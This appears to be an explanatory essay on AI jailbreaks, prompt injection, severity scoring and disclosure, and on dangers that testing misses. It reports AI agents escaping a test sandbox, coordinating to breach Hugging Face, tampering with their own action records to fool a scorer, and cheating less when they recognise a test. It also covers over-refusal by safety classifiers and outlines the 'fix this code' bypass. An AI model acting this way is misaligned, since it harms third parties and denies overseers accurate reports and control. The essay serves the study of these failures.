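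OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks. OpenAI calls a prompt injection direct when a user's own message tries to override the developer's instructions, and indirect when it is hidden in material the model reads. On OpenAI's hardest test of direct injections, GPT-5.6 Sol failed about a sixth as often as the company's best model from four months earlier. GPT-Red's own direct injections worked on it 0.05 per cent of the time. In the indirect scenarios from the competition, GPT-Red's success rate fell below 4 per cent. OpenAI found no loss of general ability and no rise in refusals of legitimate requests.

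At a 4 per cent success rate, a criminal who planted 1,000 such messages could still expect about 40 to work. The real number should be lower because these tests left out the other protections around the model.

GPT-5.6 did less well on attacks chosen to be difficult and unfamiliar. The researchers kept the more successful half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks out of the training. They also held back whole collections of tasks and everything involving AI agents that write software. GPT-5.6 resisted an average of just over 50 per cent to 89 per cent of attacks across these held-back tests, though OpenAI says ambiguous cases and grading errors make a perfect score impossible on some of them.

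The figures of 0.05 per cent and nearly half are compatible because the first covers all of GPT-Red's attempts, while the second covers attacks that the researchers selected for having often worked before. The second is the better guide to unforeseen threats. It shows that the training carried over to new tasks and stronger attacks but left many failures. Even these attacks came from GPT-Red or resembled its work, so a human attacker with a different idea might do better.

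OpenAI also says that GPT-Red has had less training with images, attacks spread over several messages, and jailbreaks. GPT-5.6 Sol's results are consistent with the last two gaps, since it resisted prompt injections far better than its predecessors but did no better than GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's test of jailbreaks in conversation.

OpenAI ran a separate automated search for universal jailbreaks on GPT-5.6, using more than 700,000 hours of processor time. According to the system card, the best jailbreak found barely reduced the model's capability. With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0 per cent of a set of cybersecurity tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6 per cent without it. By contrast, the scattered and disguised questions that got past Anthropic's older classifiers made Claude's answers much less accurate.

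When OpenAI switched the safeguards on, the same jailbreak succeeded on 10 per cent of the tasks, and after further repairs it succeeded on none. This is good evidence that OpenAI fixed that jailbreak but weak evidence about others, since AISI's experts found universal jailbreaks in every round of their own tests.

### What attackers gain

Attackers can automate their work too. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red inside the company, but the result for the ordinary GPT-5.5 is worrying because it suggests that a strong general model can do much of a red teamer's job without special training. An outsider would have to get round GPT-5.5's safeguards or use an open-weight model.

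For now, a developer that invests heavily has some advantages over attackers. It can attack its model before anyone else has access, use more computing power than most criminals can afford, and fix the weaknesses it finds. But the developer has to choose to use these advantages, and the results for Grok and Gemini show that some of the largest companies had left their models open to well-known attacks.

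Stronger models are also given more tasks, and each new task gives attackers another way to cause harm. GPT-Red attacked an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office, took orders over a chat service and set prices. After practising in a simulation, GPT-Red got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order another item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel a customer's order. A chatbot that only answered questions could not have lost the shop money in this way.

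Longer tasks can help the defender as well. OpenAI argues that serious hacking takes dozens or hundreds of exchanges with a model, and that the effort required of an attacker rises exponentially if each exchange needs a new jailbreak. If each step gets through with probability q, a task of n steps gets through with probability q^n. If q is 90 per cent and n is 50, that is about 0.5 per cent.

That calculation assumes that one refusal ends the attempt. If the attacker can repeat a refused step, he needs only about 56 tries to complete 50 steps. The argument therefore depends on the developer noticing the refusals and cutting him off. It also fails against a universal jailbreak, because the same jailbreak works at every step.

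### More resistance and more damage

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026, shows both effects. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of the requests in the company's tests of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, up from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 had not improved in this area. OpenAI credits new training methods for Astra's improvement and says that it extends to longer tasks.

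Astra is also the first model OpenAI has rated "Critical", the highest level on its cybersecurity risk scale. With the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. In one test, it broke out of a browser's protections and ran commands on the computer itself. An outside evaluation, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model found an unknown flaw in a widely used database system and wrote an exploit that let it run its own code there.

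Less than two months earlier, OpenAI had defended broad access to GPT-5.6 by arguing that the model was better at finding and fixing flaws than at using them in real attacks. It warned then that this opportunity for defenders might narrow. With Astra, it initially limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers and planned to admit more defenders later. Safeguards against criminals can also hinder people who repair software, and OpenAI expected more interruptions to legitimate work than it ultimately wanted.

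The evidence on whether Astra stays within its instructions is mixed. Earlier in 2026, agents in one of OpenAI's hacking tests broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI then built a new test based on the incident, with tempting targets outside the assigned task. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach those targets in 56 per cent of runs and Astra never did. At the end of September, however, AISI reported a related kind of misbehaviour. In its own simulations, Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that the real target depends on, more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

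The expected damage from deliberate misuse is the number of attempts multiplied by the share that succeed and the average damage from each success. In OpenAI's jailbreak tests, the share of requests that the model did not refuse fell from 41 per cent to 8.5 per cent, a factor of about 4.8. As a rough estimate, if the number of attempts stays the same, Astra's better refusals reduce the expected damage unless each success does, on average, at least 4.8 times as much harm as before.

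For phishing letters, stronger models probably favour the defender, because GPT-5.6 could already write a convincing letter and there is limited room to write a more harmful one. But in OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 could not carry out an attack on a well-protected computer system from start to finish without human help. A model that could do this would give successful attackers a capability they could not get from GPT-5.6, and a fivefold drop in their success rate may not make up for that.

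## How quickly a fix arrives and which systems it reaches

The damage from a fault also depends on how long attackers can use it. This exposure window runs from the moment an attacker could first use the fault until the fix reaches every running copy of the system. The harm done during the window is its length in days multiplied by the attempts per day and the average harm per attempt.

Suppose the invented company releases a new version of its assistant on day 0, and a variant of the stage-play trick works on it. A fraudster first discovers this on day 20 and starts making 50 attempts a day. On day 30 he posts the wording on a forum, and attempts rise to 2,000 a day. The company hears about it on day 32 and has a retrained classifier running on day 37. The window lasts 37 days, but nearly all the harm comes in the last week, which has 14,000 attempts compared with 500 before that. If the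 average loss per attempt is $10, including the many attempts that fail, the total loss is $145,000.

Retraining the classifier in three days instead of five would prevent $40,000 of that. Spotting the fraudster's odd requests on day 25 would prevent $140,000, even if retraining still took five days, because the fix would arrive just as he posted the wording. So a company can gain more by learning about a fault early than by repairing it quickly.

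### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On Tuesday 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work, and Fable 5 went to everyone else. Anthropic said in a statement, quoted in thezvi's *American Government Takes Down Claude Fable*, that its staff, governments and outside firms had attacked Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours before the launch without finding a universal jailbreak. Members of the public began trying at once, and SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* describes one hacker's claim of success shortly after the launch, which Anthropic rejected.

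Researchers at Amazon found a bypass that took very little skill. Techzine's *'Fix this code'* reports that testers gave Fable code with known vulnerabilities and asked for a security review, which it refused. When they then asked it to fix the code, it did, and after a few more steps it also wrote test scripts. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability.

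Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called the US administration about the problem on Thursday, according to ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*. At 5:21 on Friday afternoon, Anthropic received a government export control order barring all foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check nationality, so it cut off every user. Willison (2026), in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, timed the cutoff with a script that sent the model a greeting about once a minute. The last reply came shortly before 9:59 that evening, just over four and a half hours after the order.

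Repairing the model took longer than switching it off. Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable returned on 1 July, 19 days after the suspension. Anthropic does not say how long developing the classifier took. It may have taken much less than 19 days, because the company and the government also had to review Amazon's report and agree terms.

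The public had been able to use the bypass for a little over three days when Anthropic suspended the service. The suspension ended the exposure before the company had a fix, but it also cut off all of Fable's legitimate users. A developer that runs its own model can always suspend it, but Anthropic did so only under a government order.

### How serious the bypass was

The government saw the bypass as a threat to national security. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, said that a partner trusted by both the administration and Anthropic had found it, and that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the model or withdraw it. "Dario refused," Sacks wrote, according to The Tribune's *US Govt's export controls on Anthropic tied to safety fix*. He questioned how a jailbreak that let people operate a "cyber weapon" could be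 minor, since Anthropic itself had promoted Mythos in those terms. Officials also complained that Anthropic had released Fable before the government could set up a body to review such models, according to The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible*.

Anthropic replied that the bypass gave attackers nothing new. In its tests, less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic also tested whether eight models could reproduce the exploit demonstration, and all of them could, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

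Many security specialists agreed, and over a hundred signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. One signatory was Katie Moussouris, who founded Luta Security and helped establish bug bounties, programmes that reward outsiders for reporting faults. She said she was the only outside expert who had read Amazon's report. She thought the bypass was easy but that Fable's value to defenders outweighed the risk (Kahn, 2026). In *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos* (Hendrix, 2026), Stamos, who organised the letter, said Mythos was probably the best model at finding bugs but not uniquely good. He added that Anthropic was partly to blame for the trouble because it had played up the model's powers. Senator Warner questioned the government's motives and told CyberScoop that the administration had been openly hostile to Anthropic.

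The evidence favours Anthropic on the vulnerabilities in the report. But the testers used known vulnerabilities, and a weaker model's success with those does not show what Fable would find if someone asked it to "fix" code that nobody had examined. Anthropic says the technique did not unlock any ability unique to Mythos, but it bases this largely on its own tests. If Moussouris was the only outsider to read the report, the other signatories were judging the models in general. The government's order gave no details of the danger.

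The new classifier blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging, though Anthropic does not say how much more often. Anthropic had already set Fable's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, and users had complained that it refused too much. If Anthropic is right about the weaker models, those users now get more refusals and very little extra security. In a later post, Moussouris objected to "trigger-happy guardrails", arguing that the bugs stay in the software even if a model refuses to help defenders find them.

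### Scoring a jailbreak

Software companies have a shared scale for such disputes, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates how serious a flaw is. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argues that AI needs an equivalent precisely because nobody will ever fully solve jailbreaks, so developers have to choose which to fix first. In July, Anthropic published a draft scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It has four criteria:

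- Capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available, including other AI models.
- Breadth: how many different kinds of attack it helps with.
- Ease of weaponisation: how little effort and skill it takes to turn the known technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability: how easily an attacker can learn the technique.

The scores add up to a level from CJS-0 to CJS-4, and each level is supposed to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0. Assessors can raise the calculated level but not lower it. They might raise it if the jailbreak has already produced one very dangerous result, if it combines with another known fault, or if a fix will take a long time and so leave systems exposed for longer.

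Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software. The flaw became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw before anyone else knew of it would have scored high. The same jailbreak would now score zero, because every vulnerability scanner can detect Log4Shell.

On this scale, "fix this code" would score high for ease and discoverability because it is only three ordinary words, but it would still get CJS-0 if weaker models could do everything it unlocked. That was Anthropic's position in the dispute, and its own scale unsurprisingly supports it. The principle is reasonable, because blocking something attackers can easily get elsewhere protects few people. But the developer chooses the models and tasks for the comparison, and it has a reason to prefer a low score.

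The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, published a similar framework in November 2026 that scores each of four components from zero to three. The descriptions below are based on Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*.

| Component | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No better than existing tools | About as capable as the model without safeguards |
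| Capability scope | Works for one action or target | Works for at least two unrelated kinds of attack |
| Ease of deployment | Needs an expert to guide it | Lets a novice run an automated attack |
| Ease of discovery | Takes a lot of money, special access or special equipment | Anyone can look it up |

Capability gain and scope measure severity, and the two kinds of ease measure likelihood. Adding severity and likelihood gives a rating from low to critical, but capability gain sets a minimum and a maximum for the result. A well-known trick that anyone can use therefore can't get a high rating if it offers an attacker nothing new.

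According to Kumari in *Explained*, the rating is meant to help developers decide which jailbreaks to fix first. Developers' ordinary policies and security ratings should still cover a jailbreak that scores zero. Neither Kumari nor Tom's Hardware mentions a deadline for fixing a jailbreak at any rating. The Forum invited comments until 21 December and advised against relying on this first version in the meantime.

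Anthropic has made a firmer promise for the worst cases, such as a jailbreak that criminals are using to cripple power grids or banks. It says it will start putting temporary protections in place as soon as it has confirmed the severity, and it is setting up a team to monitor the main reporting channels around the clock. But the promise doesn't cover the time it takes for a report to reach the right person and for the company to agree on a severity score, which is also part of the exposure window.

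### Getting a report to the developer

Outsiders often have trouble delivering a report at all. Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (August 2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Both ran bug bounties for jailbreaks that produced help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Researchers had to be admitted to these programs and sign a non-disclosure agreement, and Anthropic's covered even jailbreaks it had already fixed.

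After the Fable suspension, Anthropic opened a separate channel for reporting cybersecurity jailbreaks. It pays nothing, but anyone can use it without signing such an agreement. Researchers may warn other developers about the same jailbreak, and may publish it after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that government pressure, more than the severity of the risk, explains why the company treats cybersecurity more openly than weapons.

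Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, excluded jailbreaks from their reporting programmes. Google said it did so because fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples. Experiments by Peng and colleagues support this claim for variants of known techniques, though a new kind of attack may well take longer to block.

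In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI's safety address a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. This is one researcher's experience, and Gleave heads FAR.AI, which tests models for developers and would probably gain from more outside testing. Still, if nobody read the email, the flaw would have gone unfixed even if the company could retrain its classifier in an afternoon.

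Keeping a jailbreak secret can also protect one company while leaving others exposed for longer. Developers have good reason to keep a jailbreak quiet until they have fixed it, but the same jailbreak often works on several companies' models, and the agreements do not clearly allow a researcher who reports it to one company to warn the rest.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearing house to receive reports, grade them, and tell all the affected developers at once, with public disclosure delayed for a limited time while they fix the faults. The CERT Coordination Center has done this for ordinary software since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI faults to the CERT center, but it will work only if developers cooperate.

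The clearing house would also publish how long each developer takes to fix its models. Without such figures, outsiders can't tell whether exposure windows are getting shorter. The dates in the Fable case are public largely because a government intervened.

### Old versions and downloaded copies

A developer that hosts its own models usually offers several of them through several services. When Fable returned to Anthropic's own services on 1 July, customers of Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms still had to wait. Anthropic kept its older models on sale throughout the suspension. When the new classifier blocks a request to Fable, the system passes it to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic says could find the same vulnerabilities. Unless Opus 4.8 has its own safeguard against the technique, the block does little to stop someone who wants only those vulnerabilities.

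The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version but can't make anybody use it. If the person running the model is honest, the problem is slow updates, as with other software. A business that hosts its own assistant has good reason to want protection from prompt injection, and it will eventually replace a model that criminals keep hijacking. Until then, the business depends on the resistance the model had when it downloaded it.

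Models vary widely in how well they resist attack. In December 2026, Gray Swan (2026), a company that tests AI systems for developers and governments, launched a self-funded public tracker of model safety. The tracker found that open-weight models were generally easier to manipulate than closed ones, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Using prompt injection, attackers compromised Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL within 15 attacks 94.3 per cent of the time, compared with 2.3 per cent for Google's closed Gemini 4 Argon. If the attacks were independent, about 17 per cent of individual attacks succeeded against Nemotron and 0.16 per cent against Gemini. Nvidia helped Gray Swan develop most of the tracker's benchmarks, so bias against Nvidia is unlikely to explain its model's poor result.

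These figures describe models with their original safeguards. An attacker who runs his own copy can remove the safeguards and has no reason to install a version that restores them, so that copy stays open to misuse indefinitely. Better refusal training would still stop people who lack the skill or patience to remove it, but they can download a copy that someone else has altered.

Thieves who stole a closed model's parameters would be in much the same position, since the developer could not see their requests or close their accounts. At first only the thieves would have the model, but if they published it, anyone could use it.

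The value of patching a closed model therefore depends on how soon an open-weight model can do the same things. The experts who signed the open letter about Fable said Chinese open-weight models were only months behind the leading American ones. They were arguing against export controls, and a small lag helped their case. The results for Kimi K2.7 show no lag for some simple vulnerabilities. They provide little evidence about harder work, such as writing reliable exploits, which Stamos considers Mythos's greatest strength.

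This lag is the "adaptation buffer" that AISI described. If the lag is six months for some dangerous ability, a patch to the closed model that arrives after three months protects people for only the remaining three. Defenders can use the time a safeguard gives them to repair their software. Moussouris cares so much about false refusals because defenders lose part of that time when the safeguard also stops them from using the model.

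### Switching to another product

Attackers don't have to wait for open-weight models to catch up if another company's hosted model will already help them. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI argues that frontier AI is only as safe as its weakest model. That is fair for harms that all the leading models can assist with, such as phishing, but weaker for an ability that only one model has, since a patch to that model can protect everybody.

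The severity scales give a low score to a jailbreak that offers no more than attackers can get elsewhere. That makes sense for a single company deciding what to fix first, but it can go wrong when several companies follow the same rule. Suppose one jailbreak gets the same help from four companies' models. Each company can correctly say that the other three models already provide that help, score the jailbreak's added capability as zero, and delay the fix. If all four fixed it together, attackers might lose that help altogether. A clearing house could avoid the problem by scoring the jailbreak once for all four models, measured against what attackers could still do after all four had fixed it.

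## Dangers that testing does not reveal

A clearing house could only warn developers about faults that somebody had already found. Testers can miss a danger because nobody thought to look for it, especially when a new model can do things that no earlier model could. They can also test for a danger and still miss it because the model behaves differently in a test.

### A harm that is not on the list

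To turn a threat model into a test, testers name an attacker and a harm, work out what the attacker would need from the model, write tasks that require the model to produce it, and decide how to score the answers. The invented company named a small-time fraudster who needs several hundred letters, so its testers ask the model for letters and check whether a fraudster could use them.

Suppose the next version of the assistant can browse the web and log in to accounts for the user. The testers add tasks in which a fraudster uses it to choose victims and answer their replies. Then the secretary of a rowing club asks it to fetch the club's race entries from a website, but her password has expired. The assistant finds another member's password in an old public document, logs in with it and fetches the entries. The threat model lists only people who want to do harm, so no test covers the secretary's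 request. The company could probably fix the fault within a week if it knew about it.

Organisations decide which harms to test for before any testing begins. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes a planning stage in which an organisation defines its system's purpose and boundaries, and these choices determine which kinds of harm get attention later. Existing standards for managing AI risk mostly address systems with a narrow purpose. The maker of a program that reads X-rays can start from that purpose and ask what might go wrong, but people use a general assistant for many different tasks. In December 2026 OpenAI wrote that it wants its models to behave as intended "across far more situations than we can ever test". OpenAI's fixed tests cover only known risks in selected settings, according to *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности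 ИИ*, a report by the Ukrainian news outlet РБК-Украина.

### Safe because it isn't capable enough

For several years, developers could argue that their models were safe because they weren't capable of doing anything dangerous. This argument covered even harms the developers hadn't listed. A model that can't write a working exploit won't produce one, no matter who asks, how they ask or what the model tends to do when nobody is watching. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* describes how companies relied on this argument, often without stating it, when they pointed to low scores on tests of dangerous knowledge.

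Once a model scores well on a science test, its developer can no longer use that test as evidence that the model is safe. This can happen quickly. GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, came out in 2023, and models reached human level on it within a year. Lab-Bench came out in July 2024, and by September OpenAI's o1-preview had scored 75 per cent on its questions about correcting laboratory instructions, close to the score of about 79 per cent for human experts with internet access. A high score doesn't prove that a model is dangerous, since correcting written instructions is much easier than making a weapon.

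Lawrence Chan of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, told Transformer that the claim then changes from "the AI cannot do dangerous things" to one that depends on people watching the AI closely. Developers have to test their safeguards as well as the model's abilities. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, which studies how to control untrustworthy AI, predicted around the start of 2025 that arguments based on a model's inability would fail within a year. In cybersecurity, such arguments had clearly failed by September 2026, when OpenAI gave Astra its highest risk rating.

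Tests of ability also become more dangerous as models improve. To show that a model can't do something, testers have to give it every chance to succeed, so they switch off its safeguards, supply tools and let it work for a long time. A weak model can do little damage under those conditions, but a stronger one can do more, as OpenAI found in July 2026.

### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, while taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI ran the test to learn how capable its models were and what safeguards they would need before release. It left out the safeguards that its customers' models have, because those would have hidden the models' full ability. Instead it relied on a sandbox, an isolated computer with no direct connection to the internet. But the agents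 could still install software through a server inside OpenAI's network, and that server could reach the internet.

| 2026 | The agents | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| May | Left notes for one another on the server and reached the internet through it | One team noticed some of this activity |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator access to the server | Investigated an alert but let the test continue |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded the server | Repaired and rebuilt it, then resumed testing |
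| 8–9 July | Started a new message board and reached the internet again | |
| 10–13 July | Found passwords online and broke into Hugging Face | |
| 19–20 July | Gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster | Noticed, traced the attack to its own agents and began to contain them |

The repair on 5 and 6 July was an example of testing and patching. Staff blocked the flaw that the agents had used, withdrew a shared password, limited what agents could ask of the server, and reported the flaw to the software's maker. Rebuilding the server also wiped the agents' message board. Testing resumed on 7 July, and by the next day the agents were back on the internet through a different, previously unknown flaw. They went on to run code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and download four private collections of code.

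METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes about 1,200 agents that should have been working separately but exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had never meant to release, though GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI's offices for the investigation.

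The agents' main aim seems to have been to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. Many had impossible tasks, because the flaw they had to exploit couldn't give them control of the software. They had worked out how to produce the secret code that counted as proof of success, but they assumed in their reasoning that the scorer would also check how they got it. They hoped that records on Hugging Face would help them fool that check. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check this, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

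The agents' written reasoning shows that many recognised the attack as outside their task. One described it as "arguably unauthorized" and carried on. Some refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data, but over 90 per cent of the 533 agents that had been active on the message board for at least four hours before the attack quickly joined in. Some agents also tampered with the records of their own actions, apparently to mislead the automatic scorer rather than people.

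METR's findings have limits. The investigators had to rely on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to read most of the about 1,300 very long transcripts. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out that OpenAI also set the dates they could examine. The investigation did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, so the only account of that comes from OpenAI.

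OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the behaviour largely to rewards in training. One agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It exploited a flaw in the testing setup to reach the original and copied it. The high reward it received made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI found that agents probed their surroundings in this way more and more often during one of the training runs behind the research model. Impossible tasks then gave the agents a reason to keep probing. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

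OpenAI removed the software server from the environment, put high-risk work in stronger sandboxes and added two separate layers of network controls. It now requires automatic monitoring of written reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or a test. Staff are expected to pause the work if they receive one of the most serious alerts and can't show within 30 minutes that it is false. The company is also training models to stop when a task is impossible and to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents. It held back some training and releases while it made these changes.

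OpenAI says the new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. In preliminary experiments, the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT for customers reduced attacks on infrastructure more than a hundredfold. These results suggest that the gap in the safeguards was a large part of the problem. But OpenAI tuned the monitor using what it learned from the incident, so the monitor may be worse at catching other kinds of misbehaviour.

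OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had broken into three real organisations. The instructions told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had left the connection open. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and continued even after identifying the system as real in its reasoning. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real computers. It had reasoned that this would be wrong on the real internet, but then concluded that the internet it could see was simulated. A research model also attacked a real company, but stopped when it recognised that the target was real. Anthropic attributes the incidents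 more to the test setup than to the models' aims, and says that the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the attacks.

### Unforeseen or underrated

People had foreseen most of what went wrong at OpenAI. The company built a sandbox because a model might try to reach places it shouldn't. Ten years earlier, its researchers had published an example of an AI system cheating for reward, and ExploitGym's creators had warned that some tasks might be impossible. Staff saw agents using the message board and the internet in late May, more than six weeks before the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them. Agents have misbehaved in other episodes too. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented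 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results.

The cooperation between agents was harder to foresee. OpenAI lists unauthorised network traffic among the risks its controls were meant to address, but doesn't mention hundreds of agents in separate tests sharing discoveries and dividing up the work. It calls the attack the first known case of a group of AI agents acting offensively without authorisation. OpenAI mostly foresaw the threat but underrated it, and the cooperation that gave the attack its scale seems to have been missing from the threat model. The leaders who handled the July repair didn't know how important the message board was, even though another team had seen agents using it.

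An earlier patch to any one flaw would probably have achieved little, since the agents found another flaw within days of the July repair. More general measures had a better chance of working. If OpenAI had removed the server in June, it would have closed every route through the server, including those that relied on unknown flaws. If it had removed the impossible tasks, many agents would have had less reason to cheat. Like Bernstein's precaution in the DNS case, these measures don't require anyone to predict the exact attack. But somebody has to take the general danger seriously enough to accept the drawbacks, which here would have included slower research.

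At Anthropic, a simpler precaution might have been enough, such as checking whether the test machines could reach the internet or listing the systems the models were allowed to attack.

The incident also shows that a patch can repair the place where a fault appears without removing its cause. The July patch repaired a server, but the model still had the habits its training had rewarded. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI concluded that alignment (whether a model behaves as its developer intends) had failed as much as security had.

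### Models that recognise a test

The misbehaviour at Hugging Face left plenty of traces that anyone who looked could find. A model with evaluation awareness could leave fewer during testing, because it may behave well only when it sees signs of a test.

Researchers look for this awareness in two ways. They count how often a model writes in its reasoning that it is probably being tested, and they examine its internal signals for awareness it doesn't put into words. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 was significantly more likely than earlier models to mention being tested. It also reported that Mythos 5 had significant awareness of being tested, which didn't always appear in its written reasoning. In October 2025, the company decided not to publish full results from one set of tests on Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model recognised the tests so often that the results might not show how it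 would behave in a real situation (quoted in Willison 2025).

For more recent models, Anthropic has published a figure based on internal signals. An investigator examines the signals behind each test conversation, and a judge scores the conversation from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that awareness of the test appears to have affected a particular choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43 per cent of conversations, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5. Cheema objects that Anthropic barely estimates how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or whether it made the behaviour better or worse.

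Suppose, for example, that the company's assistant misbehaves in 10 per cent of the conversations it treats as real and 1 per cent of those it treats as tests. If it recognises 40 per cent of tests, the testers will measure a misbehaviour rate of 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 10 = 6.4 per cent. If the next version recognises 90 per cent, they will measure 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9 per cent. The company might announce that it had cut misbehaviour by more than two thirds, even though users saw no improvement.

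One small experiment found that a model cheated much less when told it was being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task that tempted them to cheat. When the instructions began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 per cent. The same line reduced Fable 5.1's rate only from 57 to 53 per cent. The work took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

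Researchers in India found that some older models also respond to signs of supervision. They gave ten models rules to follow and told them either that someone might monitor their answers or that nobody would. The models followed the rules more often when told about monitoring. The average increase ranged from 5 to 50 percentage points, depending on the model, according to Fadelli's *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched*.

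Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. In November 2026, two OpenAI researchers, Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, compared how well six models respected warnings in a test and in similar situations from real programming work. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The models mentioned being tested in 57.0 to 83.7 per cent of test attempts, but only 4.6 to 23.5 per cent of real cases.

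What the models thought the test was for seems to have mattered most. They passed 61.3 per cent of the time when they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8 per cent when they guessed that it was about resisting prompt injections. In the second case, they presumably mistook a genuine warning for a planted instruction. The real cases matched the test only roughly, and six models is a small sample. Even so, the result means developers can't correct for evaluation awareness by assuming that every model behaves worse in use than in tests.

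### Fixes that hide a fault

Evaluation awareness is a particular problem after a patch, because the developer judges the patch by testing again. In 2025 Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, worked with OpenAI to train two models to stop taking covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding relevant information from the user. The researchers taught the models to reason about written principles against deception before acting. In tests unlike those used in training, the rate of covert actions fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent for OpenAI's o3, and from 8.7 per cent to 0.3 per cent for o4-mini.

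After training, the models' reasoning also contained more references to being tested. The researchers altered this reasoning to see whether it affected the results. The models took covert actions less often when their reasoning included recognition of a test, and more often when it didn't. Some of the roughly thirtyfold improvement may therefore have come from the models recognising tests better, though the experiment doesn't show how much.

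A patch can have this effect without any person or AI planning it. Training changes a model so that the behaviour the trainers can see earns a better score. Suppose the company catches its assistant using other people's passwords and penalises it each time. The penalties would stop if the assistant learned never to use those passwords. They would also stop if it learned to avoid using them only on websites that look like the testers' imitations, or to use them without mentioning it in its report. If the training includes only imitation websites and written reports, the score does not favour the first result over the other two.

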